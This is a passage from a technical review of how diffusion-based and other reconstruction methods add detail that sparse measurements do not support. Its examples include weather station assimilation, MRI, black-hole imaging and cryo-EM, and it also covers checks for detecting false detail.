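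Far from any sensor, a diffusion sampler reverts to the prior and fills in detail from it. A perfect sampler would do the same, so better guidance can't reduce this detail. When sensors are sparse, this is probably the largest source of unsupported detail, because most of the field is far from any sensor.

Guidance that is too strong also exaggerates weak correlations. In the two-value field with ρ = 0.1 and sensor noise of standard deviation 0.1, a reading of 1 should raise the estimate of x₂ to 0.099. Unmodified DPS raises it to 0.196, about twice as much. With ρ = 0.9, it gives 0.994 instead of 0.891.

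This happens because the effect of a correction on x₂ changes during sampling. When ρ = 0.1, a correction that raises the denoised estimate of x₁ by 1 also raises the estimate of x₂ by 0.20 at the start, by 0.10 at ᾱ = 0.5, and by almost nothing near the end. Correct guidance spreads its corrections over the whole run, so the effects average 0.10. DPS makes nearly the whole correction at the start, when the effect on x₂ is largest. These figures again assume very small steps and the unmodified step size, and tuning ζ would change them.

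### Samples that the measurements exclude

Most priors of practical interest have several clusters, such as weather maps with and without a storm. Even TMPD handles these priors poorly, because a Gaussian can't represent separate clusters.

Suppose x₀ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a sensor whose noise has standard deviation 0.1 reads exactly 1. The reading is 20 standard deviations from −1, which rules that value out. Halfway through sampling, though, x_t is still noisy enough that 2.3% of a correct sampler's samples lie at or beyond the centre of the cluster for x₀ = −1. Correct guidance returns all of them to the cluster for +1. The table shows the guidance that each method applies at the centre of the −1 cluster, as a multiple of the correct guidance.

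| Method | ᾱ = 0.5 | ᾱ = 0.7 | ᾱ = 0.8 | ᾱ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified DPS | 42 | 3.7 | 0.13 | less than 0.00001 |
| ΠGDM | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.006 | less than 0.00001 |
| TMPD | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.12 | less than 0.00001 |

As ᾱ rises, the guidance from all three methods vanishes for a sample in the wrong cluster because of the factor C. Once x_t is well inside that cluster, the model gives x₀ = −1 a probability close to one, so the remaining variance is close to zero and a small change in x_t barely changes the denoiser's estimate. The mismatch with the reading is as large as it can be, but its gradient is practically zero. From then on, only the prior score moves the sample, toward a clean, realistic −1.

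Burns and Fridovich-Keil observed this failure in experiments. To see where sampling goes wrong, they needed the correct distribution at every stage and not only at the end. They got it by replacing the prior with a finite set of N example fields. If the clean field must be one of these examples, the intractable integral becomes a sum:

p(y | x_t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x_t) · p(y | xᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that x_t came from example xᵢ, and it depends only on the distance between x_t and a scaled copy of that example. The posterior of x_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one around each scaled example, each weighted by the likelihood of the readings given that example. The formula uses no network and works for any forward model.

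The approximation's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N as the number of examples, N, grows. It needs many more examples near the end of sampling, when the Gaussians become narrow, and at the very end it can only return the examples. The researchers therefore used it as a reference for judging other samplers. They tested it on small problems whose distributions they could plot. The prior was a set of separate points, a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. With 4,096 examples, the approximation was much closer to the true posterior than any of the three methods for most of the run.

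Three of the problems had linear sensors, a prior with several clusters, and a reading precise enough to leave only one cluster. All the methods used the exact prior score, so bad training can't explain what happened:

- ΠGDM and TMPD both produced some samples in clusters that the reading excluded.
- Unmodified DPS had roughly the right mean by the end, but the wrong mean partway through and the wrong variance throughout. The single-value example above shows the same pattern.

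Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute the stray samples to an overestimate of the posterior's spread during sampling. The overestimate lets samples drift far from any example that fits the reading, and the prior score then dominates. A prior with several clusters was enough to cause this, even with linear sensors and a posterior with one cluster. Researchers had mostly blamed such failures on nonlinear sensors or posteriors with several clusters.

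The researchers also tested six problems with nonlinear sensors, using DPS alone because the Gaussian formulas don't apply. Unmodified DPS sampled clusters that the reading excluded in three of them and missed real clusters in the other three. Tuning ζ often helped, for example by correcting the balance between clusters. In one problem, no value of ζ stopped DPS from sampling excluded clusters. In another, DPS kept producing values that fitted the reading but were implausible under the prior. When ζ was too large, all the samples sometimes ended up in one place, which in some cases was outside the true posterior.

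These problems are tiny compared with a weather map, so they can't tell us how often such failures happen in practice, but they do show that the guidance itself causes them. Burns and Fridovich-Keil expect a learned prior to make the failures worse. Their example is an MRI reconstruction that omits a tumour the scanner recorded. A doctor couldn't easily see that the image contradicts the raw data, because those data are frequencies, not pictures.

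A sample in an excluded cluster usually disagrees with the readings, unlike a false wave in the null space. Comparing the sample with the readings should therefore expose the error, provided the clusters differ at the sensors by more than the noise.

### Does DPS sample or maximise?

DPS images look good, which is odd if its guidance is so far from correct. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, suggest that DPS works more like a maximiser, which searches for the most probable answer, than like a sampler. They tested DPS on 512 × 512 pixel photographs shrunk 8-fold in each direction, and compared it with StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically to enlarge images.

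At every guidance setting except the weakest, the DPS score was further from StableSR's than the unconditional score was, so adding the guidance made the score worse. This is expected from the single-value example, where guidance that is 51 times too strong misses the correct value by 50 times that value, while no guidance misses it by only the value itself. Images were nevertheless best at ζ = 4.8, the setting with the largest error. The average score, which should be zero, was 5.86 at that setting, compared with about 0.4 for both the unconditional model and StableSR.

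The other evidence is that DPS samples vary little. Xu and colleagues drew 50 samples from each method and calculated the standard deviation of every pixel. The average was 0.0453 for DPS and 0.3939 for StableSR, nearly nine times as much. If StableSR's spread were correct, DPS samples would vary far too little.

There is good reason to doubt that comparison. StableSR is a trained network, not a known posterior, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether DPS varies too little or StableSR too much. The StableSR figure is also implausibly large. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, samples that vary by 0.39 around their own average can't have a PSNR above about 14 decibels, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the limit would be about 8. Either would be a very poor match to the original photographs, yet StableSR had by far the best LPIPS of the methods compared. The same number, 0.3939, appears elsewhere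 in the paper as StableSR's average score, so the figure may be a copying error.

The spread of DPS samples can be roughly checked without StableSR. Samples from an exact posterior have a standard deviation equal to their typical error divided by √2. DPS had a PSNR of 22.33 decibels on this task, which corresponds to an error of 0.076 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.153 on a scale from −1 to 1. Exact samples with errors of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.054 or 0.108. The measured 0.0453 is 16% below the first figure and 58% below the second. DPS samples therefore probably do vary too little, but by much less than a factor of nine. On the 0-to-1 scale, the shortfall might even disappear, because averaging the standard deviations of different pixels gives a lower figure than averaging their variances.

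The maximiser hypothesis is best read as a matter of degree, because a true maximiser would return almost no variation, while unmodified DPS in the single-value example keeps half the correct variance. Xu and colleagues also changed DPS to maximise explicitly at each step, which improved its images. This result is consistent with their hypothesis, but image quality is not evidence that the samples have the right spread.

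If repeated DPS samples of a reconstructed field agree on a detail, that is weak evidence that the sensor readings support it. The samples may agree only because the guidance was too strong.

### Can a better sampler fix this?

Each of these methods fails in its own way, and *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if one-way functions exist, no approximation can be both fast and accurate for every prior. One-way functions are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

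The idea is to build a prior from such a function f. Each field has two halves, one encoding a random bit string s and the other encoding f(s). Generating a field is easy, because one only has to pick s and compute f(s). Now suppose the sensors measure only the half that encodes f(s). A posterior sample must contain an s that produces the measured f(s), so any fast posterior sampler would also be a fast way to invert f.

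The proof also has to show that a diffusion model could learn this prior; otherwise the difficulty might lie in the model rather than the sampling. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in very fine detail. A measured value always lies on a comb of closely spaced points, and the bit determines whether the comb is shifted by half a spacing. At high noise, both combs blur into the same smooth Gaussian, so the score is simple. At low noise, a network can round each value to the nearest point on the comb. A network of reasonable size can therefore represent the score accurately at every noise level, and sampling from the prior is fast.

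In this example, the readings contain enough information to determine the unmeasured half. The only obstacle is computing time, not sparse data or training.

*Rejection sampling* is slow but always works. It draws complete fields from the prior until one matches the readings. If one field in ten matches any given reading, and the readings are independent, it takes about 1,000 draws to match three readings and 10²⁰ to match twenty. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method can do much better in the worst case. With only a few noisy sensors, rejection sampling can be practical, and it avoids every approximation described above.

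The theorem concerns the worst case, and temperature or pressure fields presumably don't contain cryptographic functions. When the prior is Gaussian, exact sampling is easy, as TMPD shows. But the theorem still limits what anyone can guarantee. Daras and colleagues list several methods that are exact in the limit of unlimited computation, for example by tracking a large population of candidate samples. Gupta and colleagues note that for some priors this population would have to be impossibly large. The same caution applies to newer guarantees that hold only in a limit, such as the one in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026). A guarantee for a fast sampler has to rely on some property of the prior, and that property is usually hard to check when the prior is learned from simulations or images.

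## Where has unsupported detail been found in practice?

Researchers can demonstrate sampling failures on small problems because they know the true posterior. They don't know it for a real instrument, so they need to compare suspicious details with something else, such as a complete simulated field, a sensor left out of the reconstruction, or a slower and fuller scan. The kinds of error they can find depend on which of these they have.

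### Equal fit at the sensors, different fields

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Multi-Scale Physical Fields from Extremely Sparse Measurements with an Autoencoder–Diffusion Cascade*, worked with far fewer sensors than most studies. Their method, Cas-Sensing, reconstructed four kinds of field:

| Field | Grid | Share of points observed | Number of sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-surface height, from stereo cameras | 256 × 128 | 0.1% | about 33 |
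| Simulated vorticity (local rotation of a fluid) | 64 × 64 | 0.1% | about 4 |
| Simulated flow past a cylinder | 256 × 96 | 0.05% | about 12 |
| Ocean temperature, in 15 regions | 480 × 128 each | 0.1% to 1% | about 61 to 614 per region |

Experiments on wave height and vorticity compared Cas-Sensing with a baseline that combined an ordinary diffusion prior with guidance much like that of DPS. Both methods needed strong guidance to match the noise-free readings, and both then matched them about equally well. Over the full field, though, the baseline had larger errors, and the gap widened as the guidance became stronger.

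Drawing 100 samples with each method showed why. Samples from the ordinary prior fell into two groups of similar size. One group was close to the true field, while the other agreed with the sensors but had the wrong large-scale structure in regions without sensors. With Cas-Sensing, most of the wave samples were in one accurate group, and the vorticity samples formed a single group. The two groups from the ordinary prior fit the theory of feasible sets, which predicts that realistic fields with the same readings can differ greatly.

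Cas-Sensing works in two stages:

1. An autoencoder takes the readings and their positions and returns one smooth, complete field m. It learns this by predicting hidden points from 1% or 2% of the field.
2. A diffusion model generates the remaining detail, d, given m. Guidance then moves the sum m + d towards the readings.

Yi and colleagues picked new random sensors at every step of training the second stage, so that the diffusion model would train on many imperfect versions of m. Without this resampling, guidance still reduced the mismatch at the sensors but hardly changed the full-field error.

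### Does fixing the coarse structure hide ambiguity?

Every Cas-Sensing sample for a given set of readings starts from the same m, so the samples can differ only modestly in their large-scale structure. This could remove a sampling error or hide a real uncertainty. Suppose the readings leave two possible structures a distance D apart, and the more likely one has probability p. The table gives the mean squared error in units of D².

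| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior sampler | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Sampler that returns each structure half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always return the likelier structure | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the two structures were equally likely, committing to one would bring no gain on average. An advantage over many fields would therefore suggest that the readings made one structure more likely and that the guided sampler had not used this information. In that case the first stage does remove error. But if the more likely structure has probability p = 0.9, the first stage also picks the wrong one in about one field in ten, and all 100 samples for that field then show the wrong structure. An exact sampler would show the correct structure in about 10 of its 100 samples.

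Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage discards less likely structures, and they recommend a probabilistic version when the large-scale structure is ambiguous. They did not measure how often this ambiguity occurs. Four sensors seem unlikely to determine the large-scale structure of a vorticity field, although the same force drives all 10,000 of their simulations, so the autoencoder may have learned part of the large-scale pattern from the training set. They compare the first stage to a search for the most probable structure, but since they train it on squared error, it should behave more like an average, which would blur two equally likely structures together.

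Cas-Sensing also did better with noisy readings. When the noise reached 20% of the readings' standard deviation, nearly all the vorticity samples from the ordinary prior moved into the inaccurate group, while those from Cas-Sensing stayed accurate. However, Yi and colleagues kept the guidance weight fixed as they raised the noise. In the noise-free vorticity test, the weight was 5 × 10⁸. If this is interpreted as an inverse noise variance, it corresponds to a sensor error of about 0.00004 on data scaled to a range of 1. If they used a similar weight in the noise tests, the sampler treated very noisy readings as practically exact, which probably caused some of the instability.

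Sensor positions also affected the results when Yi and colleagues tried five layouts for wave height. With one layout, the ordinary prior did as well as Cas-Sensing. With two others, it matched the sensor readings equally well, but its full-field errors varied much more. With the remaining two, it did not match the readings properly at the chosen guidance weight. For the cylinder and ocean data, Yi and colleagues report low errors for Cas-Sensing but don't compare it with the ordinary prior, so those experiments can't show how much the first stage helped.

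### Weather maps and the stations left out

Meteorologists call this kind of reconstruction *data assimilation*. They combine scattered observations with prior knowledge, usually a recent forecast, to estimate the state of the atmosphere. In *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales* (2024), Manshausen, Cohen and colleagues tried this with a diffusion model on a grid with points 3 kilometres apart. They trained the model on maps of wind and rain over Oklahoma from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model that itself assimilates observations.

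In the first test, the model reconstructed an HRRR map it had not seen from a regular grid of the map's points. With 1.6% of the points, the result was very similar to the original. With 0.3%, or about 50 points, the model still recovered the larger features but got some of the smaller ones wrong. The test used a single map and one sample per setting, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

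They used the same map to test whether some variables could support detail in another. They gave the model complete maps of rain and east–west wind but no information about north–south wind. The model reproduced the north–south wind well around gust fronts, where air cooled by rain sinks and spreads along the ground. The result differed more from the original in the north of the map, where the rain data gave much less information about the wind.

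Manshausen and colleagues then guided the model with real readings from 40 weather stations and tested the results against 10 stations they had left out. The average of 15 samples was closer to the readings at those 10 stations than HRRR was, even though HRRR had assimilated wind readings from all 50. They reported that root-mean-square error fell by around 10%, but their tabulated mean squared errors imply somewhat larger reductions of 16% and 22% for the two wind components and 13% for rain.

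That improvement comes mainly from averaging the samples. Single samples, the sharp maps that look most like real weather, did not clearly beat the HRRR weather model. For east–west wind, a single sample had a mean squared error of 2.00, about the same as HRRR's 2.08, while the average had 1.47. For rain, a single sample was worse than HRRR, at 6.79 against 5.82.

### A larger test on 11,849 stations

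Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DiffusionPDE, ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*. They trained generative priors on ERA5, a global *reanalysis* (a record of past weather that combines a forecast model with observations) with grid points about 30 kilometres apart. They then reconstructed temperature, dewpoint (a measure of humidity) and two wind components for 360 separate hours in 2023. They gave each method readings from 70% of 11,849 US stations and used another 15% only for testing.

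The classical competitor was *3D-Var*, which fits a field to the readings while keeping it close to a *background* field. Huang and colleagues used the ERA5 map for the same hour as the background. The generative methods received only the station readings for that hour, yet the best of them had 35.7% less error than ERA5 at the test stations, compared with 33.3% less for 3D-Var. With only 1,000 stations, the reductions were 21.7% and 13.8%. The generative method's error was therefore about 4% lower than 3D-Var's with the dense network and 9% lower with the sparse one.

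These results are good evidence against distrusting all generated fields. The test stations were in parts of the map that the methods had to fill in, and the filled-in values there were more accurate than ERA5, an established reanalysis. Even with the sparse network, the generative methods reduced ERA5's error by 16% to 18% at test stations whose five nearest sensors were on average 100 to 160 kilometres away, compared with 3% to 5% for 3D-Var. The prior had learned real relationships between distant places, so a reading could support detail far from its sensor.

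The comparison still needs some caution because the 3D-Var in this test smooths equally in all directions and treats each variable separately, which makes it much simpler than the versions weather services run. The generative methods used 16 samples for each hour, presumably averaged, which would lower their error as it did in Oklahoma. A grid with 30-kilometre spacing can't represent a small storm cell, so the benchmark tests regional accuracy more than fine detail.

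With the sparse network, the advantage in temperature and dewpoint also disappeared beyond about 150 kilometres from the stations, where the generated values were less accurate than ERA5, although the winds were still better. 3D-Var stayed close to ERA5 because it returns to its background where no reading constrains the field. The generative methods revert to the prior there, which makes them less accurate because ERA5 contains information about the hour that these methods were not given. Half of all US locations are more than 142 kilometres from their five nearest stations in the sparse network, so the problem affects a large part of the map.

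At one hour, ERA5 overestimated the west-to-east wind at all 64 test stations on the shores of the Great Lakes, with an error of 5.09 metres per second. The generative methods reduced this error to about 2.4 and 3D-Var reduced it to 2.81. Over the water, the generative maps continue the correction smoothly, while the 3D-Var correction fades with distance from the shore. There are no stations on the lakes, and Huang and colleagues warn that the values there can't be verified, so nobody can tell which method was right over the water.

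### Fitting the stations too well

The benchmark also shows that a close fit can be misleading. The table gives the reduction in ERA5's error with the sparse network, averaged over the four variables.

| Method | At stations that guided the reconstruction | At test stations |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Var | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| Flow matching, full guidance | 69.8% | 21.7% |
| Flow matching, simplified guidance | 80.1% | 7.6% |
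| Flow matching, optimised starting noise | 48.0% | 12.6% |

The method that best fit its own stations was the least accurate at the test stations, where its temperatures were 8.8% less accurate than ERA5's. It used simplified guidance, which saves computation by skipping a step in full guidance, differentiating through the network, that DPS includes. Without this step, each correction changes only the grid points next to the station, rather than all the points that the prior links to it. The rest of the field has to adapt during later sampling steps, and it evidently adapted badly. A single station's error is also easy to fit when there are few neighbouring stations to constrain the field.

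3D-Var can fail in the same way. When Huang and colleagues removed its background term in the dense network, its improvement rose from 49.7% to 64.7% at the guiding stations but fell from 33.3% to 12.6% at the test stations. Too little prior information can therefore cause wrong values between sensors, just as a learned prior can.

### Changing the sensor layout

Sensors fail, move and get replaced, so a method may face a layout that it didn't see in training. In *PDE-OBS*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects seven kinds of network, none of them generative. They simulated fields from seven equations and observed them in nine patterns, including random points, rows, columns, clusters, and everything outside a missing square. They trained one model for each combination of equation, network and pattern, 441 in all, and tested each model on all nine patterns. The task was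 to reconstruct a complete field for three of the equations, and to make a short forecast from an incomplete starting field for the other four.

For all 49 pairs of equation and network, the average error was higher on unfamiliar sensor patterns than on the familiar one, with a median ratio of 10.5. The error usually rose even between patterns with the same number of sensors, so the number of sensors doesn't explain the increase. A model trained on the new pattern did better with the same readings in 93% of all the comparisons, so the readings contained information that the transferred model did not use.

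More sensors could increase the error. Xu and colleagues trained models with half the points visible, then tested them with 80% visible. The error fell for only 13 of the 49 models, and the median model's error rose by 58%. The readings contained no noise, so the problem was entirely the networks' failure to handle an unfamiliar input. In the reconstruction tasks, the networks made errors even at points whose values they had received, which a simple comparison with the readings would reveal.

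Training on a mixture of patterns helped in the five cases the researchers tried. It removed the largest failures, some of which had errors more than 1,000 times those of a model trained specifically for the pattern in question. The mixed models were still usually less accurate than these specialized models, with errors typically 1.2 to 3 times as large.

These figures may not carry over to sparse networks, because every pattern in PDE-OBS covers at least half the field. Guided priors don't have this problem, although the wave-height experiments show they can still be sensitive to the layout during sampling.

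### MRI scans that doctors prefer

An MRI scan is faster if the scanner skips some frequencies. Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers, reconstructs images from such incomplete data. It alternates between a neural network that cleans up the image and a step that adjusts the image to better match the measured frequencies. Siemens Healthineers trained it on more than 25,000 complete image slices from volunteers. It returns one image per scan and doesn't sample from a posterior, so it isn't a generative model in the sense used here.

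*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (Ruff, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Deep Resolve Boost in 33 patients who had just had brain tumour surgery. Each patient had conventional scans, with a faster version for Deep Resolve Boost immediately after each one. The faster scans took 42% less time on a 1.5-tesla scanner and 29% less on a 3-tesla one. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist then rated the images without knowing which was which.

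They strongly preferred the faster scans. For FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from fluid, they chose the deep-learning version 91% of the time at 1.5 tesla and 97% at 3 tesla. The lowest figure was 69%, for T2-weighted images at 3 tesla, the only category in which rated image quality did not improve significantly. The two versions were almost identical on standard measures of structural similarity.

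These results do not establish whether the added clarity was real. The similarity measures used the conventional scan as their reference, which is noisy and incomplete. The raters judged quality and confidence, which a convincing false detail could raise as easily as a true one. At 1.5 tesla, they also reported more leftover tumour on the deep-learning images, with the largest difference in the neurosurgeon's assessments, which identified four additional cases. The additional findings might be tumours that the conventional scan missed or features that only looked like tumour. The study had no independent evidence, such as a later tissue sample, to show which they were. The two protocols also used different types of T1-weighted scan at 1.5 tesla, so the network may not be responsible for the whole difference.

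*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared 113 pairs of conventional and Deep Resolve scans from 26 patients, covering the brain, spine and several other regions. Four neuroradiologists rated the scans without knowing which method had produced them. They found a banding artifact that appeared only in the deep-learning images, but no clear case in which it hid disease. With so few patients, they could easily have missed a rare but serious error. If such an error occurred in one of every 100 scans of a certain type, and each patient had one scan of that type, there would be a 77% chance that none of the 26 scans contained it.

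Zeller explains in *Hints for DeepResolve*, the manufacturer's own advice, that the software tends to smooth regions that would look very noisy in a conventional image, which can mislead people used to conventional scans. Radiologists normally recognize a poorly measured region by its noise, and smoothing removes that sign even if it adds no false structure. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that excessive smoothing can imitate a typical sign of cancer or erase subtle findings near the edge of the prostate.

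Hallucinations are easier to confirm when a complete scan exists for comparison. The second fastMRI challenge, a public competition held in 2020, gave research teams brain scans with most of the frequencies removed and compared their reconstructions with the complete originals. Matthew Muckley and the other organisers published several examples of false structure. One reconstruction from about a quarter of the data contained a blood vessel that wasn't there, and one from about an eighth contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual image-quality metrics did not reveal these hallucinations. Radiologists found them by looking at the images. The networks responsible predicted the full image directly and were not generative models.

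### A black hole without a reference image

Astronomers can't take a complete scan of a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, and each pair measures one wave component of the image at a time. In 2022 the collaboration released its image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The image was hard to reconstruct because the data covered few components and the gas around the black hole changed during the observations.

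The team first tested its methods on synthetic data, simulating what the telescope would have recorded from known shapes, including rings, discs and other sources without a central hole. It kept the algorithm settings that recovered those shapes. Applying these settings to the real data gave thousands of images that all fitted the data, which the team sorted into four groups. Three groups, each with thousands of images, show a ring, but the bright spots sit at different places around it. The fourth, with only hundreds, shows no clear ring.

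The published picture, an average of all these images, shows a ring with three bright spots. The data support the ring much better than the spots, though a reader could easily miss this difference. The great majority of the images contain a ring, while the position of the spots depends on the choice of algorithm and settings. However, the group sizes are not probabilities, because they also depend on which settings the team tried. Most of these algorithms relied on simple assumptions, such as smoothness, and none needed a neural network to produce detail that the data didn't determine.

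### A protein map and a portrait made of noise

Cryo-electron microscopy determines the shape of a protein from many images of frozen copies. The protein is barely visible in each noisy image, so researchers align and average the images. If they use a template for the alignment, it acts as a prior and can create the structure they hope to find.

A well-known demonstration uses a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template. Aligning 1,000 images of pure noise to it and averaging them produces a recognisable portrait. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels of independent noise with variance 1, and a program tries 10,000 positions for each image and keeps the one that best matches the template. If the matches at different positions are treated as independent, the best one is typically 3.85 standard deviations above average. Each aligned image then contains the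 template at strength 3.85 in noise of total length 100, so its correlation with the template is only 0.04. Averaging 1,000 images leaves the template at 3.85 but reduces the noise to 3.2, which raises the correlation to 0.77, and averaging more images of noise would raise it further.

Richard Henderson, a pioneer of the technique, used this example in 2013 to criticise a newly published map of the protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The map's reported resolution was 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). He and two other specialists, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam, argued in separate letters that many of the selected images might contain no protein. The group that made the map defended it. Later that year, other teams published structures from X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy that agreed with each other but not with the disputed map. These teams had used a modified form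 of the protein, so the comparison was imperfect, but the agreement between two techniques was strong evidence against the disputed map.

Henderson and others also developed a more direct check around the same time. They replaced the finest detail in the raw images with noise and repeated the whole analysis. Any fine structure that still appeared must have come from the procedure.

### What each study could detect

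The cases differ in what served as the truth, and this largely determined what the researchers could find.

| Case | What served as the truth | Generative model? | What went wrong or stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves and vorticity, Yi and colleagues | Complete fields | Yes | Wrong large-scale structure between sensors |
| Oklahoma map, Manshausen and colleagues | Complete weather-model map | Yes | Some small features wrong with 0.3% of points |
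| US stations, Huang and colleagues | Stations left out | Yes | Temperature and dewpoint worse than ERA5 far from stations |
| New sensor layouts, Xu and colleagues | Complete simulated fields | No | Errors typically 10 times larger |
| Brain-tumour MRI, Ruff and colleagues | None, only a conventional scan | No | Extra tumour findings that nobody verified |
| fastMRI challenge | Complete scans | No | False vessel and false cleft |
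| Sagittarius A* | None, only agreement between images | No | Bright spots at different places on the ring |
| HIV protein | Structures from other teams | No | Much of the map in dispute |

Five of the eight cases did not involve a generative model. Direct prediction, hand-written assumptions and a template can all add detail that the measurements don't determine. One practical advantage of generative models is that they can return several different answers. Yi and colleagues discovered the two groups of fields only because they drew 100 samples. Deep Resolve Boost gives a doctor a single image and doesn't show what else would have fitted the data.

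The clinical studies reported the most favourable impressions and had the weakest means of detecting false detail, so their results can't be compared directly with those from fluids or weather. Complete fields allow a much stricter test, but when they come from the same simulator or weather model as the training data, they can't reveal errors that the prior learned from that source. The left-out weather stations could reveal such errors because they recorded the actual atmosphere. Comparison with their measurements showed that the generative methods had corrected some errors in the reanalysis used to train them.

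## How can unsupported detail be found in a single reconstruction?

A forecaster or radiologist usually has one reconstruction of a case and no true field to compare it with. They usually also have the readings, the forward model and a rough noise level, which allow some checks. They can run stricter tests if they have a collection of realistic fields or a generative model that can draw many samples. The true field is available only in trials, so people can use methods that need it to evaluate a reconstruction technique, but not to check a new patient's scan.

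### Comparing the reconstruction with the readings

The check that needs the least computation is measurement consistency, which uses the *residual*, the readings minus the reconstruction's simulated readings. With m independent readings of noise variance σ², the true field's squared residuals add up to about mσ², and this sum typically varies by σ²√(2m). The same holds for exact posterior samples, because they have the same statistical relationship to the readings as the true field. A posterior mean fits the readings more closely. In the two-value field, the average squared residual for the measured value is 0.25 for a sample, which equals the noise variance, and 0.05 for the posterior mean. A very small residual is therefore suspicious in a sample, although it is normal in a posterior mean.

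A local failure can go unnoticed in the sum of squared residuals. With 10,000 sensors, this sum typically varies by about 141 in units of the noise variance, while an error of five noise standard deviations at one sensor adds only about 25. Noise alone would produce a residual that large in less than 1% of sets of 10,000 readings, so it is worth mapping the residuals as well as summing them.

Residuals can expose samples from clusters that the readings exclude and networks that change values they were given, but they can't expose a false pattern in the null space. Noise also hides patterns close to the null space. Suppose six sensors with noise variance 0.25 measure the stretched wave sin(0.99πx/Δ). A false wave of amplitude 1 adds an average of 0.22 to the sum of squared residuals divided by the noise variance, which has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The amplitude would have to reach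 about 5.7 to raise the sum by two standard deviations.

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it conflicts with the measurements and *extrinsic* if it doesn't. They planted both kinds in brain MRI reconstructions and measured the mean squared error inside the altered patches:

| Reconstruction | Error in the measurements | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
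| Ordinary DPS | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic hallucinations had nearly twice the image error of the ordinary reconstructions but fit the measurements better, so ranking the images by residual would have ranked the hallucinations higher.

### Splitting the image into measured and unmeasured parts

For a linear forward model, one can calculate the split into a measured part and a null-space part with the *pseudoinverse* A⁺, which turns readings into the smallest field that fits them as well as possible. For weather stations, it puts each reading at its station and zero everywhere else. For MRI, it sets the missing frequencies to zero. For a reconstruction x̂, the split is

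x̂ = A⁺A x̂ + (I − A⁺A) x̂

The first part is in the measurement space and the second is in the null space. Bhadra and colleagues use a truncated pseudoinverse, so that the second part covers their generalized null space. They define an error map for each:

measurement-space map = A⁺A x̂ − A⁺y

null-space map = (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x)

Only the second formula contains the true field x. Suppose the sensor in the two-value field reads 1.5, the reconstruction is (1.3, −0.9) and the truth is (1.1, 0.4). The measurement-space map gives 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 for x₁. The actual error is 1.3 − 1.1 = +0.2, so the map has the wrong sign because it compares the reconstruction with a noisy reading. The null-space map gives −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3 for x₂. This error accounts for 98% of the total squared error, but calculating it requires the true value of x₂.

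The null-space part of the reconstruction, (I − A⁺A)x̂, can be computed without the ground truth. It shows which visible structure the instrument did not measure directly, but not whether that structure is correct.

Bhadra and colleagues tested null-space maps on simulated MRI scans that sampled a third of the frequencies. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it on 69 adult and 69 pediatric images. They compared it with two methods that need no training images. Within the regions that each method's map flagged, the median structural similarity to the truth (SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.84 for the U-Net on adult brains, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On pediatric brains, the U-Net's median fell to 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76, so the learned prior helped only on the kind of brain it was trained on.

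The maps also separated different causes of error. One false structure appeared in all the reconstructions and in an ordinary error map, but not in the null-space map. It was caused by phase errors added to the measurements, not by the prior. However, the researchers flagged regions by keeping roughly the top 5% of each processed map and discarding small specks. Such a rule will usually flag something even in an excellent reconstruction, so it can locate the worst areas but can't show whether an image contains a hallucination.

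The split is also hard to compute for large instruments, and it requires a forward model that manufacturers may not disclose. It is of little use when the task is only to remove noise, because every pattern is then measured and the null space is empty, but a denoising network can still invent structure.

### Searching for other fields that fit

A more direct way to doubt a detail is to find a realistic field that lacks it and fits the same readings. Iagaru and colleagues do this with a collection of example fields:

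1. Run the forward model on every example.
2. Keep the examples whose noise-free readings lie within the noise limit ε of the actual readings.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair that remains, and return the pair that is farthest apart.

The largest distance is an estimate of the feasible set's diameter, which limits the accuracy of any method. The pair of fields may be more useful than the distance, because an expert can compare them and judge whether the difference matters. The search doesn't require the true field or a particular reconstruction.

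The search needs a collection large enough to contain matches. Iagaru and colleagues tried it on more than 16,500 brain MRI slices, with measurements that simulated an eightfold faster scan. They didn't know a suitable value of ε, so they looked for the slices with the closest measurements and tested whether noise could explain the remaining difference. A trained network still recovered details specific to each slice, so noise couldn't explain it. The search therefore found no matches, which shows only that the collection was too small. Matching many measurements at once by chance is as unlikely here as in rejection sampling.

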